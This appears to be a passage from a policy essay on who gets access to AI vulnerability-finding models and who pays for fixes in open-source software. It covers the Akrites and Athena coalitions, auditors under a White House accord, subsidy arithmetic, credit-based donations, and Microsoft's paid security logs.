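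Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, told Cybersecurity Dive that a clearinghouse could do real good by checking reports before they reach maintainers. She doubted that CERT/CC had enough analysts for this, and said the Treasury had neither the mission nor the relationships. She also warned that a central store of unpatched flaws would be a "juicy target." Alex Stamos of the security company Corridor went further, seeing "no need for the government to step in." Corridor belongs to Athena, a private alternative, so he has a stake in that argument. But he also wanted the government to restaff CISA, the agency Congress had already given this job.

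The nonprofit Linux Foundation (2026) announced its **Akrites** project on June 25 with 19 founding members, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and several security vendors. Members contribute engineers or money, and Alpha-Omega, a fund within the foundation, provides the initial funding. A shared response team works with maintainers on fixes and keeps flaws confidential until disclosure. If a critical package has no active maintainer, Akrites will act as "maintainer of last resort."

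Those last words alarmed some open-source developers. In a July message that Perez (2026) quoted on a security mailing list, Eli Schwartz wrote that he had heard members could pay their dues in AI computing credits and that Akrites would take over projects that didn't fix flaws fast enough. He objected that volunteers had gone without financial support for 20 years. Perez asked where the rules said this. Wheeler (2026) replied that the last-resort role applies only where nobody is maintaining the software, which matches the announcement. The claim about dues is still hearsay, but it matters because an AI developer that paid in credits would gain influence over a shared institution by giving away its own product.

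Jonathan Corbet, who edits the Linux news site LWN, argued that a flaw AI models can find isn't secret, and that treating it as secret may only delay the fix. Someone replied that once the easy flaws are gone, access to a strong model won't be enough to find the rest. The rising number of duplicate finds supports Corbet for now and is a reason to keep periods of secrecy short, though publishing a flaw with no fix would still hurt users who can't protect themselves.

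Athena belongs to Chainguard, a security vendor. Tech Newsday's *Chainguard joins push to protect open-source software from AI-powered vulnerability hunting* (2026) reports that the company committed $50 million and 100 engineers to protecting open-source software in June. IBM and Red Hat had just announced a similar project, Lightwell, with $5 billion and 20,000 engineers. Help Net Security's *The Chainguard Athena coalition already shipped 2,000 patches* reports that Athena had handled more than 20,000 findings and produced 2,000 patches for 500 projects by the time it went live.

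Athena's members submit flaws they have found, and Chainguard builds repaired versions of the software. Chainguard's *Athena* explains that members can get these versions through its product, Chainguard Libraries, for 30 days before disclosure, while its other customers get them on the day of disclosure. Like earlier businesses that sold early warning of flaws, Chainguard has a reason to prefer slow public fixes, though the 30-day limit keeps that reason weak. Chainguard also gives details of the flaws to partners such as Cloudflare and Akamai, which can block attacks on behalf of organizations that do nothing themselves. A hospital with one IT employee may benefit more from this protection than from any AI model.

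Athena would be the wrong choice for a neutral gatekeeper because a vendor runs it. Gold Eagle would bring in the government's own conflict of interest. Akrites has a nonprofit host and both developers trust it, but they and their largest customers are among the companies that support it. Akrites would need independent funding and a different board before it could judge their rivals.

### Could outside evaluators check access decisions?

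Some outside evaluators already work inside AI developers. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced it had given six staff of the nonprofit METR access similar to employees'. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI described agreements with METR and three other organizations. Each works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

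People with this kind of access could see things an outside reviewer never would, such as a message from a salesperson asking for a favor. But their job is to assess the risks of AI models. To check access decisions, they would need a wider scope that included customer files, and they would probably need colleagues who understand competition. The developers would also want to redact applicants' names, which is acceptable as long as the published report states how many applicants were rivals and what happened to their applications.

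The White House accord of September 29 will bring in more outsiders. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX promised four layers of control. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists these as internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee. The companies agreed to hire their auditors by December 31 and to have minimum standards in place by January 31, 2027. The promises remain voluntary, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

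The accord covers what models can do and whether they behave as intended, but it doesn't mention how developers choose their customers. A developer could treat vetting as one of its safety controls and have the auditor examine it. But a safety auditor would look for dangerous applicants who were approved, not honest ones who were refused or kept waiting, which is where commercial bias would mostly show up.

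An auditor checking whether access is neutral would need every application, with its dates, the reasons for the decision, the applicant's spending, and whether the applicant competes with the developer. Statistics alone would often fail to reveal bias. If a developer refused 40 percent of applications from rivals and 20 percent from similar non-competitors, an auditor would need about 80 applications from each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference, and there may not be that many rivals. The auditor would therefore have to compare similar files by hand. The auditor would also need to check whether partners got each new model on the same day as the developer's own scanner.

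The auditors may have conflicts too. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that the accord doesn't say who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs a firm that sells AI audits and would benefit from stricter qualifications, but the accord does leave these questions open. For example, a cybersecurity firm that also does penetration testing may have to apply to the developer for access to the developer's best model, and such a firm shouldn't audit the process that decides its application.

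### Three ways to favor defenders

Neutral rules do not settle which defenders should come first. In 2025, AI policy researchers proposed "differential access," which means shaping access to AI hacking skills so that defenders gain more than attackers. It has three strategies:

- **Promote access.** For low-risk capabilities, the developer opens the model to everyone or actively encourages defenders to use it, with discounts or early access.
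- **Manage access.** For medium risks, it vets users and gives the more trusted ones fewer restrictions.
- **Deny by default.** For the highest risks, it admits only a few defenders and watches them closely.

The developer chooses whether to promote access, manage it, or deny it by default based on how capable the model is, how securely the defender could use it, and how many people depend on that defender. Among today's programs, OSS Scanner, Anthropic's free service for maintainers, promotes access to the results. Defense Access manages access to the model, and Specialized Access comes close to denying it by default.

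The more dangerous the model, the more skilled and secure a defender must be to get access to it, and hospitals, schools and water companies are often neither. The proposal recognizes that tiers could widen the gap between rich and poor defenders. One of its answers is for a government or developer to keep the model to itself, use it to run realistic test attacks on hospitals that ask for them, and give each hospital a list of what to fix.

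This kind of test service reduces the risk of misuse, but whoever runs it chooses whom to test first. If a developer runs the service and also charges for repairs, it has the same conflict of interest that Office Depot had when it offered free computer checks and sold the repairs.

### Who needs a subsidy

Money should go to defenders whose own gain is too small to justify work that would help many others. Suppose the hospital-software company could search its code and fix what it finds for $50,000, with $10,000 going to the model and $40,000 to its programmers' time. The work would reduce the company's expected losses by $20,000 and those of its 60 hospitals by $5,000 each.

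| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Cost of the work | $50,000 |
| Benefit to the company | $20,000 |
| Benefit to the hospitals | $300,000 |
| Smallest subsidy that makes the work worthwhile for the company | $30,000 |

The company won't do the work unaided, although everyone together would gain $270,000. Free access to the model doesn't change that, because the company would still spend $40,000 to save $20,000. It needs at least $20,000 on top of the free access.

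By this test, Anthropic was only half right to choose Glasswing members by reach. Protecting the very large organizations it added in June matters a great deal, but many of them have enough at stake to pay for their own protection. A subsidy does more for a supplier that would otherwise do nothing, and a company serving 60 small hospitals would never rank high by reach.

### What the donations and credits buy

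Alongside up to $100 million in credits for Glasswing, Anthropic gave $4 million in cash to open-source security. Alpha-Omega and a sister organization, the Open Source Security Foundation, received $2.5 million through the Linux Foundation, and the Apache Software Foundation received $1.5 million. In August, Anthropic added a Defender Advantage Fund with $35 million in credits. The fund supports patching serious flaws in widely used projects, automating scans and repairs in ways others can copy, and making projects resistant to whole classes of attack. It was due to start with a few large pilot grants.

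We can work out how much use of the model $35 million buys. If 80 percent of the tokens are input and 20 percent are output, the average price is

0.8 × input price + 0.2 × output price

| Model | Price per million input and output tokens | Average price | Tokens for $35 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview (April) | $25 and $125 | $45.00 | 778 billion |
| Mythos 5.1 | $10 and $50 | $18.00 | 1.94 trillion |
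| Mythos 5.2 (November) | $8 and $40 | $14.40 | 2.43 trillion |

The second row uses Anthropic's price list, and the third uses Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Split evenly among the 680 open-source projects in which Anthropic had reported flaws, the fund would now buy each project about 3.6 billion tokens, worth about $51,000.

More tokens don't necessarily mean more finished work. CloudZero reports that when Fable 5.2 replaced Fable 5.1, the price per token fell by 20 percent, but the cost of a task at maximum effort roughly doubled, so the newer model must use about two and a half times as many tokens per task. Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, so at maximum effort the fund may pay for only half as many tasks as before, though probably better ones. Recipients can avoid some of the extra cost by using less effort on easy code.

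OpenAI's $1 billion commitment is larger but harder to compare because it is aimed more at essential services than at open-source projects. In the Akrites announcement, OpenAI's cyber lead described Patch the Planet, in which experts use OpenAI's models to help maintainers check reports and finish fixes. That is closer to what an overworked maintainer needs than credits alone. A weakness of the $1 billion commitment is that OpenAI wants customers to use it all within six months. A hospital can run many scans in that time but may need years to replace old equipment in which the scans find flaws.

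### Who pays for the fixing

Only $4 million of Anthropic's $139 million in credits and donations, about 3 percent, is cash that can be used to pay people directly. If a full-time maintainer costs $150,000 a year, that would pay for about 27 maintainers for one year. The $35 million fund would pay for about 233 if it were cash.

The case of libxml2, a small program for reading structured files, shows what happens when nobody pays the maintainer. Apple, Google and Microsoft all build it into their operating systems. According to LWN, its maintainer, Nick Wellnhofer, funded his work through Google's bug bounties and similar programs until that income ran out, and a donation from Google later let him resume for a year. He eventually announced that he would no longer keep reported flaws secret while he fixed them. Socket's *libxml2 maintainer ends embargoed vulnerability reports* quotes him as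 saying that these companies "make billions of profits and refuse to pay back their technical debt."

AI developers didn't write the flaws they report, and users are better off if somebody finds them before an attacker does. But a developer that sends a volunteer maintainer hundreds of reports creates work for the volunteer and publicity for itself. It could pay maintainers for their time. At $2,000 for each valid report, the 5,087 flaws that Anthropic had disclosed by November would have cost about $10 million. Payment should depend on a finished fix, so money doesn't go to projects that only collect reports. Even then, the fee might encourage maintainers to count trivial flaws as valid, or lead the developer to report fewer flaws to save money.

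The companies that build free software into their products have at least as strong a duty to pay, and Akrites gets some of them to contribute. Techzine's *Linux Foundation receives 12.5 million for open source security* describes another pool of money, which Alpha-Omega and the Open Source Security Foundation manage. A shared pool is fairer than separate gifts because it can pay for dull projects that everyone uses but no donor would choose.

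### Whether credits create dependence

An organization can spend Anthropic's credits only at Anthropic. Suppose a foundation uses $200,000 in credits a year to scan its projects every month, and builds its tools around Claude. When the credits end, it must pay $200,000 a year, rebuild the tools for another model, or stop scanning. Anthropic spent less than $200,000 a year to provide the credits and may have gained a paying customer.

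The foundation may still be better off with the credits than without them. The flaws it has fixed stay fixed, and many charities accept gifts with worse conditions. Dependence becomes a problem when the foundation needs the donor for ongoing protection, or keeps quiet about the donor's faults because it hopes for another grant.

Cash avoids most of this, since the foundation could buy a cheap model for broad searches and the expensive one for hard cases, and spend the rest on people. If developers will only give credits, they could pay them into a common fund that issues vouchers valid at any participating developer. They could also announce the end date a year ahead and promise a fixed low price afterwards. Developers should have little objection to vouchers if their main aim is to protect open-source software, but will dislike them if they mainly want new customers.

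### Microsoft's security logs

In 2023, Microsoft charged extra for detailed logs showing who had opened which email messages. That year, hackers linked to China broke into email accounts that Microsoft hosted for more than 20 organizations, including the US State and Commerce departments. The State Department noticed because it had paid for the logs. Customers on cheaper plans didn't have them and couldn't have found the break-in the same way.

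Under pressure from the government and the press, Microsoft announced in July 2023 that it would give customers the most important logs at no extra charge. Federal agencies had them by February 2024, and Microsoft doubled the standard period for keeping logs from 90 to 180 days. The company could evidently have afforded this earlier, since it had reported more than $20 billion a year in security revenue in January 2023.

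Criticism of Microsoft continued after the logs became free. In September 2025, Senator Ron Wyden asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate the company after a ransomware attack on the hospital chain Ascension. He blamed an outdated form of encryption that Windows still accepted by default, and compared Microsoft to an "arsonist selling firefighting services to their victims." Microsoft replied that the old encryption made up less than 0.1 percent of its traffic, that disabling it immediately would break customers' systems, and that it planned to phase it out. That is a fair reason to go slowly, but it doesn't explain why customers should pay extra to detect failures in Microsoft's own service.

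The comparison fits AI developers only in part. Microsoft made the email system that the hackers entered, while Anthropic and OpenAI did not write most of the software their models attack. They have no general duty to scan the world's code for free. The closest equivalent to Microsoft's logs is the record a developer keeps of how customers use its models. If those records show that someone used a model to attack a hospital, the developer should tell the hospital promptly and for free, whether or not it is a customer. This would take little extra work, because developers already monitor for misuse. It would not work where a customer is exempt from data retention, or where the attacker used an open model that nobody monitors.
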